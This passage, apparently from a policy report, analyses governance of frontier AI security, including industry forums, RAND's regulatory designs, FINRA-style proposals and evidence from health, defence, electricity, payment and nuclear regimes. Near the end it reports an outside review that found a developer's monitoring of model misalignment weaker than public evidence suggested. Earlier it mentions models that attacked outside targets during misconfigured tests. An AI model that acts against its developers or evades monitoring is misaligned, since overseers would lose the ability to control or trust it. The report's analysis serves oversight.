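No public measure shows whether members of any of these groups changed their security because of the guidance. The Forum says information shared in the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gives no figures and names no control that a member installed as a result. CoSAI has worked on a scorecard companies can use to assess their own AI security, according to its *Mission and Scope*. It doesn't appear to have published any members' scores.

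Secrecy explains part of this. A company can't easily announce that it has just fixed a vulnerability that a rival reported. But before each new document and again a year later, the Forum could ask its members which controls they have in operation, and publish the totals without naming companies. If two of the six companies required two administrators for copying weights before the advice and five did afterwards, that would be decent evidence that the advice worked, although some might have made the change anyway.

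An organisation can also know good practice and still fail to carry it out correctly. On 31 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside targets during security tests, because a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic already knew that such tests needed network limits, and the Forum's 2024 recommendations include boundaries between parts of a network. Another document would probably not have prevented the mistake, but someone might have found it by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment.

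External audits could eventually provide better evidence. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, six companies, including four Forum members, agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

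### Cheap membership, cautious advice and competition law

Critics can object that membership requires almost nothing of a company. The Open Secure AI Alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in its first eight days, and few of the newcomers can have changed their security in that time. A company can put the group's name on its website, send someone to the meetings and leave its controls as they were. Customers and politicians may then assume it is better protected than it is.

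Supporters can answer that some members contribute engineers' time, software and information that could embarrass them, and that the Forum has allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and evaluations. Easy entry also helps useful advice spread, especially to companies without AI security specialists. These are good reasons to have such groups, but they don't make membership a sign of strong security. It could become one if members agreed to be checked by one another, as nuclear plant operators do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

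More seriously, a group looking for consensus tends to recommend what its members already do. The Forum's 2024 document aimed to set out how companies "currently approach frontier AI security". Its advice on encryption covers weights in storage and in transit, but not while a chip is using them, which is the problem confidential computing addresses. It also doesn't mention hardware limits on outgoing data. RAND had recommended both measures earlier that year, and both would have required members to buy or build something new.

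The Forum did describe the document as a starting point, and a list of ordinary measures can still help the member that is furthest behind. Its 2026 guidance on agents is more ambitious. It describes CaMeL, a design that turns a user's request into a small program and tracks where every piece of data came from, so that text in an email can't become a command. Such guidance can spread one company's new idea to the others. But all the members want to sell agents, and customers will pay for safer ones. Defences against a state that wants to steal model weights have much less commercial appeal, so consensus is most likely to fall short there.

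Competition law also limits what rivals may agree to. If the Forum's members agreed to delay new models until all had reached SL4, they would be jointly restricting what they sell, and a regulator or a customer could challenge the agreement even if its purpose was good. An agreement to boycott chips without certain security features could face similar challenges. Yet such agreements might overcome each company's fear of going first.

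Sharing information about threats is much safer legally. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The Forum's narrow categories and list of permitted uses help keep its exchanges within that description. Even so, the legal work took time, and the Forum announced the agreement 20 months after receiving its mandate to arrange sharing in July 2023. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that companies still needed clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them share.

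Without waiting for Congress, the Forum could ask the Justice Department whether it can go further. The department has a procedure for telling companies in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement. The members could submit a modest one, such as a shared deadline for hardware limits on outgoing data.

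## The case for bodies that can certify or compel

A frontier developer that ignores the Frontier Model Forum's advice faces no penalty. People who want a stronger body think advice will never be enough while each developer fears falling behind its rivals. A rule that binds every developer would remove that fear. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, gives the example of Anthropic, which dropped a safety commitment on new models because it saw little sense in making unilateral promises "if competitors are blazing ahead".

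Supporters of bodies that can certify or compel disagree about whether the power should go to the industry, a government agency, or an industry body that the government supervises. They also disagree about how much power is needed. A certifier can only grant or withdraw a certificate, which matters to a developer as much as its customers care about it. A body that can compel may fine a company or stop it from training or releasing a model.

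### Three regimes designed by RAND

Mitch and colleagues designed three hypothetical regimes to show how such power might work, drawing on American security rules in other industries and on 17 interviews. To see how they differ, suppose a developer has forgotten to close the accounts of some former contractors, who can still log in to the servers that hold its model weights.

Under industry certification, a consortium of developers and security experts would set the standards, with government officials attending but not voting. Joining would be voluntary, so a company that expected to fail could stay out, but one that joined would agree to accept the consortium's findings. The company would register its model, assess itself and hire an accredited auditor, and a committee would then decide whether to certify it. If the auditor found the contractors' accounts, the committee would give the company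 a deadline for closing them. If the company missed the deadline, the consortium could suspend its certificate and publish the reason, but couldn't fine it or interrupt its work.

Authorisation for federal use would rely on the government's buying power. The General Services Administration already runs FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, and would add a branch for AI developers. A developer would submit a security plan, pass an outside assessment and receive an authorisation lasting perhaps two years. If it then left the contractors' accounts open, officials could revoke the authorisation and warn other agencies that use its models. The developer would lose its federal business but could continue its other work.

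The protection required under this regime depends on the data the model handles. In RAND's illustration, personnel records would require SL3 at most, law-enforcement data SL4, and secret intelligence SL5. No organisation has currently reached SL5, so the government would have to waive its own rule or stop using frontier models for secret work.

Government-enforced standards would need an act of Congress. The act would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as it was then called, into a regulator with a five-member board chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The regulator would sort developers into tiers by how much computation they use to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations.

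| Tier | Training computation | Main duties in RAND's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10^26 operations | A plan to stop state attackers, regular audits, break-in tests by government hackers |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^26 | A plan for the basic controls, a yearly audit |
| 3 | Fewer than 10^23 | Registration, basic controls, self-attestation |

The basic controls would roughly match SL3. Tier 1 developers would also have to achieve results at about SL3 or SL4, such as keeping state hackers away from the weights, but could choose how. So even RAND's strictest regime wouldn't require SL5.

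A top-tier developer that discovered an intruder using one of the contractors' accounts would have 72 hours to report it. The regulator might treat the open accounts as a critical failure and allow 30 days to fix it. If the developer still did nothing, fines could start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a suggested cap of 2 per cent of annual revenue. A company with revenue of $20 billion would reach its cap of $400 million after 78 days. Since a frontier model can cost billions of dollars to train, the company would probably worry more about the regulator's power to halt training or release until the problem is fixed.

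Computation is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, because a small model can be dangerous if its developer trains it for a harmful purpose. RAND's design partly avoids this problem by placing whole developers in tiers, so a small internal model without safeguards should come under the same security plan as the developer's largest model.

### How RAND rates the options

Mitch and colleagues rated these three regimes alongside their fourth option, the voluntary partnership between companies and government.

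| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary partnership | Low | Low | Low |

A legal duty covers every high-risk developer, so the regulator can set strict requirements without losing any of them. Members may leave a voluntary scheme that is equally strict, so its organisers have a reason to require less.

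These ratings are informed people's judgements, and nobody has measured any of them. The researchers found too little public data on how well existing regimes protect companies to draw a firm conclusion about which kind gives the best security. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies. They rate industry certification as a light burden in their report's summary but a moderate one in the detailed comparison.

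The "high" rating for government enforcement also assumes that Congress passes a strong law and that the regulator can hire people who understand AI. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that the government may lack that expertise, and that companies following a regulator's orders may do only what the checklist requires. Industry experts might pick cheaper measures that protect more. A weak law could therefore be worse than a good consortium, though a consortium would still have no power over a developer that refused to join.

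### How FINRA polices brokers

Several proposals from 2026 try to combine industry expertise with legal force by copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, non-profit self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms that works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's regulator of financial markets. A firm must join FINRA before it can trade securities for customers. Fees from more than 3,000 member firms fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which Thomas notes is almost as large as the SEC's.

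FINRA writes rules on matters such as record-keeping and staff supervision. Its examiners inspect the firms, and it can fine them, suspend them or permanently ban them from the business. A firm can appeal a penalty within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the SEC as the "public backstop" in this arrangement. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and can add to them or delete parts. It also requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger revisions often take a few months.

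An AI version could make one of RAND's recommended controls compulsory, such as the limit on data leaving the servers that hold the weights. Technical staff, some of them on loan from developers, would draft the limit. The board and the government supervisor would approve it, and examiners would test it at every member's data centre. All the developers would bear the cost at the same time, so none would have to go first. With authorisation from Congress, the companies could agree on a common rule without breaking competition law, something the Frontier Model Forum can't safely do.

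### From an article to a planned institution

Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed this model for AI in the online journal Lawfare in April 2026. Congress would create a supervising agency, require every large developer to join, and recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the self-regulatory organisation.

Two months later, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the idea, calling for a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO) funded by the industry and overseen by a federal agency. Membership would at first depend on having trained a model with 10^26 operations, until there was a better test based on what a model can do. Outside auditors would check each developer once a year. Before releasing a substantially new model, a developer would attest that it had followed its own published framework. The paper leaves some doubt about how much of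 this a company could refuse. Google's president of global affairs describes the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026).

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave the idea much more publicity with a personal essay on 14 July. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that developers would share their models with the new body up to 30 days before release, so that it could test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Sharing would be voluntary until the tests had proved reliable. After that, models from any country would have to pass before anyone could deploy them in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, and hoped it would be running by the end of the year.

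Microsoft's chief executive was among those who endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful (Kahn, *A FINRA for AI?*, 2026). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. It was still unclear what the body would test or who would pay for it, according to Claims Journal's summary of the Bloomberg report, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

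The government's version then stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. The companies continued without it, and on 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information reported that the three planned to set it up without government oversight.

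Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is expected to set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has explained what it could do to a member that broke the rules. In late September the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but it appears not to have launched by early December. The six developers that promised the White House they would hire auditors by 31 December will therefore probably choose them before the Authority can certify any.

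### How much of this is about security

Most of these plans are mainly about testing what a model can do. They include less about protecting the model from theft, and some include hardly anything about it.

| Plan | Protecting models | Testing models |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's three regimes | Almost everything | Very little |
| Thomas, April | No rule on guarding weights | Most of the suggested rules |
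| Google, June | Each company's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, and auditors check that the company follows it | Shared benchmarks for help with hacking and weapons |
| OpenAI, June | Required protection of unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, with yearly outside audits | Compulsory government evaluation |
| Hassabis, July | Encouragement to follow strong cybersecurity practices | Independent tests before release |
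| Standards Authority, September | Nothing specific reported, though certified auditors could check it | Standards for tests before release |

The difference matters because a model can pass every test and be stolen the next day. A body that only tests models would leave the contractors' accounts open.

Google's proposed audits would cover security, but they would measure a company against its own promises. An auditor who checked only those promises would have had no reason to object when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard shortly before announcing that it had met the standard. Google sees these audits as a first step, to be replaced by audits against common standards once those exist.

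The reports would also be confidential, and a company could correct its faults before the auditor finished writing. Confidentiality is sensible while a weakness is unfixed, since publishing it would help attackers, but it's harder to justify a year after the company has fixed it.

Thomas later suggests that each developer appoint safety officers, licensed by the self-regulatory organisation, to sign off on evaluations. The suggestion is meant for safety testing, but similar licensing could strengthen the SL5 standard, which relies on a company's own security chief to certify a protected building. A chief who could lose a professional licence over a false certification would have a good reason to refuse to sign it.

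### The case for a state regulator

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a government agency with the power to block unsafe models. Axios compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA must approve a new airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, and it can ground every plane of that type if it later finds a fault. An AI agency that worked this way would again mostly check the product. But the FAA also approves factories, and an AI agency could similarly inspect data centres.

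A state regulator doesn't depend on the companies for its budget, and its heads answer to elected politicians. Like a public standards institute, it can draw on secret intelligence, but it can also impose rules on developers that would never join an industry body. These are strong arguments for having a regulator oversee security in particular, because a stolen model mostly harms people who have no vote in such a body.

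OpenAI made the democratic argument in June, shortly before it began working on a private body. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) holds that governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules. It proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. The centre could only recommend changes, and the developer would make the final decision and publish its response. If the centre ran out of time or staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The blueprint is firmer on security. It calls for enforceable consequences when companies breach their obligations, and proposes that outside assessors periodically examine how developers protect their models and what they run internally.

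Thomas replies that a direct regulator could work in theory but that Congress wouldn't give it what it needs. Good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, and Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that. Since the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter, the president can also dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a regulator's priorities may change with every election. The president couldn't dismiss the board of a non-profit.

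The point about salaries is convincing. The one about independence is weaker, because in Thomas's design the government supervisor approves the rules and the budget and hears appeals, which would give a determined president plenty of influence. But a state agency doesn't escape the industry's influence either. The FAA left much of the safety work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

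### What the June executive order does in practice

At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that, on paper, compels nobody. It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

It began to look different on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate legal power, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Axios describes two and a half weeks of negotiation without established rules. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, then released it to the public after talks and testing. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing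 system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Developers therefore know that the government can stop a release overnight, but they can't look up what would cause this or how to prevent it. This is a poor way to improve security, because a security chief can get money for a new control by pointing to a rule that requires it, but can't point to an unpublished framework. The episode was also about who could use the models, and neither Axios nor Thomas mentions any condition about protecting the weights.

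It did change the companies' incentives, however. Hassabis called the crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call", and a developer that fears another sudden ban has a reason to prefer a body with written rules. That fear may be the main pressure behind the Standards Authority, and it will last only as long as the companies take the threat seriously.

### FINRA's own record

Critics of the FINRA model can point to FINRA's own record. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to obey the rules. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases. SLCG found that in the first year FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, though at least 13 seemed to qualify. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokers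 who fund it over the investors it should protect.

SLCG's clients sue brokers, so its count may be on the harsh side. Bennett's complaint is harder to dismiss, because he used to run the department that sought the fines. FINRA's leaders defend the model. Its board chairman, who called himself "a firm believer" in it in a FINRA (2026) conference report, is also chief operating officer of Raymond James, a large brokerage group. FINRA now seems open to more transparency and easier credit for cooperating, changes that would mostly help the firms, according to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*.

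Thomas answers that a new body could learn from past scandals. In the 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq exchange avoided certain price quotes, which kept their profits high, and the SEC responded by requiring more public members on the governing board. FINRA created a whistleblower office after the fraudster Bernie Madoff went undetected for years. Thomas adds that a body with perhaps a dozen members would be far easier to watch than one with 3,000, where a fraudster like Madoff can hide.

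A small membership also has a drawback. FINRA can expel a brokerage firm, and the firm's customers will find another. If an AI body suspended one of the largest developers, millions of users and several government agencies would lose a service they rely on, so the developer might not believe the threat. A more credible penalty for security failures would be to forbid the company from moving weights to a new data centre until it had passed an inspection. That would delay the developer without cutting off its customers.

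### The largest firms and the smallest

An industry body may also write rules that suit its biggest members. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Tech Policy Press's *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticises Google's plan for helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

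Security rules offer many opportunities for this. A requirement for chips with specially protected memory would suit Google, which designs its own chips, and could shut out a start-up that has to buy whatever is on sale. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because Google's engineers might sincerely think it the best rule.

Thomas would guard against capture in several ways. Independent directors would outnumber industry directors by two or three, and the members would elect the industry directors together, though in April Thomas had wanted a seat for every firm. The government supervisor, not the members, would decide which companies must join. Developers would also want examiners to look closely at their rivals, which should help enforcement. Compute providers would pay the fees and pass the cost on to their customers, so no developer could threaten to withdraw funding.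 This last safeguard is weaker because Google, Microsoft and Amazon both sell computing and develop models.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes a stricter separation, in which the industry could pay for shared testing equipment but not for any of the work of writing the standards. Its writers, who include former chief AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, compare industry funding to the way companies paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. This separation seems the better safeguard, since drafting rules costs far less than testing models and a foundation or a government could afford it.

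Even fair rules may hurt small firms, because much of the cost of security is fixed. Staffing one SL5 room around the clock takes eight or more people, which would be at least a fifth of a 40-person company but a negligible share of Google's workforce. Mitch and colleagues report that small firms already find federal security rules for contractors a serious barrier. Thomas replies that anyone who can spend billions on training a frontier model can afford to comply.

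This is true today, but a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will start to cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. The supervisor would have to keep raising it or replace it with a test of capability. Small developers could also rent space in a data centre that had already passed inspection and share the cost of the guards.

### Spies and courts

The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a regulator with access to every leading developer would become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. Even if it never held any model weights, its files would list the weaknesses in each company's defences. Examiners could reduce this risk by working on the developers' premises and leaving the detailed findings there. Google would limit auditors to a standard set of documents, which is safer still, but auditors can't tell from documents alone whether a skilled intruder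 could get in.

There is also a legal objection. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional and that copying it for AI would repeat the error. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends an AI version because conventional federal rulemaking is so slow, but notes that the Examiner had called for FINRA's abolition a year earlier.

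American courts apply a doctrine that bars Congress from giving public power to a private body unless a government agency keeps control. In April, Thomas wanted minor rule changes to take effect immediately, but by July had concluded that the supervising agency must approve every new rule before it takes effect. The newer design is more likely to survive in court, but it gives up some of the speed that was a main reason for choosing this model.

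### A self-regulator with no government behind it

The Standards Authority would largely avoid the constitutional problem because it would have no public power. But it would also lack the features that make FINRA effective. No law would force a developer to join, and no agency would step in if the Authority ignored a violation by one of its founders. If it expelled a member for leaving its contractors' accounts open, the member could carry on as before. The Authority looks like the industry certification body to which RAND gave medium-low ratings, except that RAND's version had a written procedure for suspending certificates.

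Supporters can say that voluntary bodies sometimes become compulsory, as Hassabis intended this one to. A working body could develop its tests and train its auditors while Congress debates, and a law could later make the results binding. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads a safety research group, accepts the practical case for starting this way. But according to Kahn, Bengio also wants independent audits and a clear, precise plan for making the scheme mandatory. The Authority has published no such plan. Without one, its founders could keep it voluntary for as long as they wanted.

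Thomas suggests two ways to give such a body some force before Congress acts. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect it from antitrust lawsuits. Federal agencies could also refuse to buy from any developer that didn't follow government-approved standards. Together these could produce something close to a shared deadline for hardware limits on outgoing data, and developers that missed it would risk losing federal contracts. Both measures require the White House to agree on what it wants, and it had not done so when the draft order stalled.

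## Do security rules take hold without outside checks and penalties?

A standards body that can't punish its members depends on their willingness to follow its rules. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI may turn out to be such a body. Supporters of voluntary rules expect that willingness to be high, because developers have valuable property and reputations to protect, and their engineers don't want to look careless in front of people they know at rival firms. Mengesha suggests that openness may improve coordination a good deal without any legal commitment, because each company could see how the others intended to act. Supporters of binding rules expect most companies to fall short despite good intentions.

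If voluntary rules work, an inspector who arrives with little warning should find the promised controls in place. If they don't, the inspector should find large gaps, which should shrink once inspections are regular and failures are penalised. Older industries have tried several combinations of rules, checks and penalties, and some kept records.

### Eight American regimes

Mitch and colleagues collected the widest set of cases. They say there are seven but list eight, probably because their later comparison leaves out FedRAMP.

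| Regime | What it protects | Who runs it | Can a company stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical facility standards | Dangerous chemicals | Government | No, until the law lapsed in 2023 |
| Electricity security standards | The power grid | Industry body and government | No, since a 2005 law |
| Nuclear regulation | Power plants | Government | No |
| National Industrial Security Program | Secrets held by contractors | Government | Yes, by refusing secret work |
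| Defence contract clause | Sensitive but unclassified information | Government | Yes, by refusing such contracts |
| FedRAMP | Federal data in commercial clouds | Government | Yes, by not selling to agencies |
| HIPAA | Health records | Government | No |
| PCI DSS | Payment card data | Industry | Only by not handling cards |

For each regime, the researchers studied why it began, who led it, what it required, how it checked compliance and how it responded to failures. Their 17 interviews, from January to March 2025, dealt mainly with which controls AI developers find hard and where the government could help. The interviews therefore add only a little evidence on whether the older regimes worked.

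Mitch and colleagues concluded from audits that companies are less likely to comply fully when nobody independent checks them. They admit that public data can't show which regime gives the best security, but this doesn't contradict their conclusion. An audit can find that a required control is missing without showing how often intruders got in or whether another regime would have kept them out. Their cases also include no comparison group, because all eight industries had common rules and some way of enforcing them.

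### Health records under self-assessment and audit

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires American doctors, hospitals and insurers to identify threats to their electronic records and reduce the risks to a reasonable level. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, can fine organisations that break the rules. But in the early years the office mostly let organisations assess themselves and rarely audited one except after a complaint or breach.

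The HHS Office for Civil Rights audited 166 healthcare organisations and 41 of their suppliers in 2016 and 2017, using random selection within categories such as hospitals and pharmacies. It examined 63 of the 166 on security and scored each from 1 (compliant) to 5 (no serious attempt to comply). According to its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020), only nine of the 63 (14 per cent) had a broadly adequate analysis of their risks, and none scored a 1. Four (6 per cent) were doing enough to reduce the risks. The suppliers did slightly better, at 17 per cent for analysing risks and 12 per cent for reducing them. Some organisations sent in documents on other subjects, such as a patient's insurance cover, and others sent a template manual with no sign that anyone had used it.

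Random selection makes this the best evidence in RAND's collection, though the auditors worked only from documents, so a clinic with sound security and poor paperwork would have failed. Of the 56 organisations that replied to their draft results on risk analysis, 20 said they had misread either the law or the request. Even so, the security rule had been in force for more than ten years, and poor paperwork can't easily explain a failure rate of 94 per cent on reducing risks. A binding law with fines attached had not been enough to secure compliance when hardly anyone checked.

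Audits did little to fix the problem, because they were narrow and the Office for Civil Rights seldom followed them up. *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2024) reports that the audits tested at most eight of 180 requirements. Two of the eight concerned security, and neither covered technical or physical protection. The office found serious problems at more than 70 organisations, but it didn't require any of them to correct faults and opened follow-up reviews of only three. It then did no more audits for years, citing a lack of money.

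Many of the audited organisations welcomed the findings and sent detailed plans for improvement, but the office didn't confirm that the organisations had carried out those plans. An earlier round of audits, begun in 2011, had covered 115 organisations and found the same weaknesses in assessing and reducing risk. This suggests that the earlier audits did little to improve the industry as a whole, though the two rounds covered different samples and so can't show whether any one hospital improved.

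### Defence contractors' assurances

Many Pentagon contracts require companies that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information to implement a list of NIST controls. For years, the department let contractors attest to their own compliance.

In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors were protecting controlled unclassified information on their own networks. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) started with 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million. The auditors dropped 17, for example because a contract had expired or the company didn't hold such information on its own network. They then added one contractor they had assessed the year before, for a total of ten, and reported on the controls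 at nine of them.

According to the detailed findings, all nine failed to require multifactor login everywhere, though the figure in the summary is seven. Seven allowed weak passwords, and six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities. These controls are basic, and a frontier developer would need much stronger ones against a foreign state.

The contractors had different reasons for not using multifactor login. A system administrator at "Contractor D" said it was a financial hardship for a small business. "Contractor F" had decided that its building was secure enough without it. "Contractor A" installed it before the audit ended, without waiting for a penalty.

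The audit covered nine companies that weren't chosen at random, so its results can't be generalized to all 12,000. But it also found that the Pentagon's contracting offices had no process for checking contractors' controls and didn't always know which contractors held the information. MeriTalk reported that another audit by the same audit office found that four of ten academic and industry research partners didn't enforce multifactor login.

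The Pentagon has since decided that many contractors must pass an outside assessment before they can win certain work. It began phasing in the requirement in November 2025, so it is too early to know whether the assessed companies are better protected. Audits of the government can also go unheeded. The DoD Office of Inspector General still lists two of its 2019 recommendations as open. At least one of them was addressed to the department's chief information officer, who had disagreed with it.

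### Electricity before and after the 2005 law

The electricity industry tried voluntary rules for more than three decades. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the industry set up a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write rules for keeping the grid running. Some companies didn't fully follow the rules, and NERC had no power to enforce them.

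In August 2003 an even larger blackout spread from Ohio to New York and Ontario. Investigators found that some of the companies involved had broken several of NERC's rules. Congress gave the rules legal force in 2005, after NERC asked for the power to punish violations.

An industry body has little reason to ask for power over its own members if persuasion is working, so NERC's request is quite strong evidence against purely voluntary rules. It is weaker evidence about security, because the rules broken in 2003 covered matters such as monitoring the grid, training its operators and warning neighbouring companies of trouble. Mitch and colleagues also give no compliance rates from before 2005 to compare with later ones. Binding rules haven't ended violations, but they do allow penalties when violations are found. In 2019, after 127 breaches of its security standards were found at one utility,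 NERC penalised the company $10 million.

### Certificates for insecure shops

The payment card industry has its own security rules, checks and penalties. The card companies' joint council writes the standard, PCI DSS, and a merchant that ignores it can face fines passed on by its bank. Online merchants generally also need an approved company to scan their websites regularly.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested those scans in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020). They built a mock online shop, BuggyCart, with 35 security flaws they could switch on and off, and ran six commercial scanners against it. None fully followed the council's scanning guidelines, and scanners passed the shop while it still had serious flaws. The researchers then ran their own simple scan on 1,203 real shopping sites, and 86 per cent had at least one fault for which they should have lost their certificate.

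The test was well designed because the researchers knew exactly which flaws were there to find. It covered only the automated scans, and larger merchants also need an assessor's visit. Still, merchants choose and pay their own scanning companies, so a scanning company that fails too many merchants may lose them to a more lenient competitor. The same problem could arise under the White House accord, because AI developers will hire their own auditors.

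### Peer pressure among nuclear operators

The best case for voluntary rules comes from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which can't fine anyone. American nuclear operators founded it in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and all of them belong to it.

INPO reviews each plant about every two years. A team of around 20 people, including staff on loan from other operators, spends roughly two weeks at the plant. They watch control-room crews, follow maintenance jobs and question staff, then compare what they find with INPO's own standards, which are higher than the legal minimum. The plant receives a grade from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but has traditionally shown them to all the operators' chief executives at a private yearly meeting. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how embarrassing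 this could be for executives whose plants had poor grades.

The book's title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could finish the whole industry. They also share financial risk. If an accident costs more than the owner's insurance covers, federal law requires every reactor owner to contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. The operators insure their plants through a mutual company that requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs money even though INPO doesn't impose a fine.

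Operators also answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at every plant and can take away a licence. In Rees's account of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, peer pressure succeeded once the plant couldn't reopen without the commission's consent. INPO's reviewers had criticised the plant's management for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company bluntly that its reform plans weren't good enough, and the company's two top executives left early the next year.

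The American nuclear power industry's record since 1979 is impressive. Its reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88 per cent in 2000. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and no American plant has had another accident as serious as Three Mile Island.

Nobody can say how much of this is due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members to compare, and the commission introduced many new requirements in the same years. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that opening electricity markets and selling plants to larger owners had raised the affected reactors' output by about 10 per cent. Both INPO's reviewers and the commission's inspectors also missed a serious fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

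These figures also measure accidents and breakdowns, while security has to hold against people who look for weaknesses that nobody has checked. The commission, rather than the nuclear industry's own peers, tests for this by staging mock armed attacks on each plant at least once every three years.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Frontier developers have begun to let outsiders examine them without being legally required to. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's reviews deal mostly with the risk that AI agents act against their developers, and only slightly with theft. But they are some of the best evidence of what outsiders find when they review a frontier developer's private account of its safeguards.

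*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The reviewers agreed with the claim, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

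That last finding resembles what the auditors found at hospitals and defence contractors, where controls looked worse from the inside. But it comes from one limited review of one company, and the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing.

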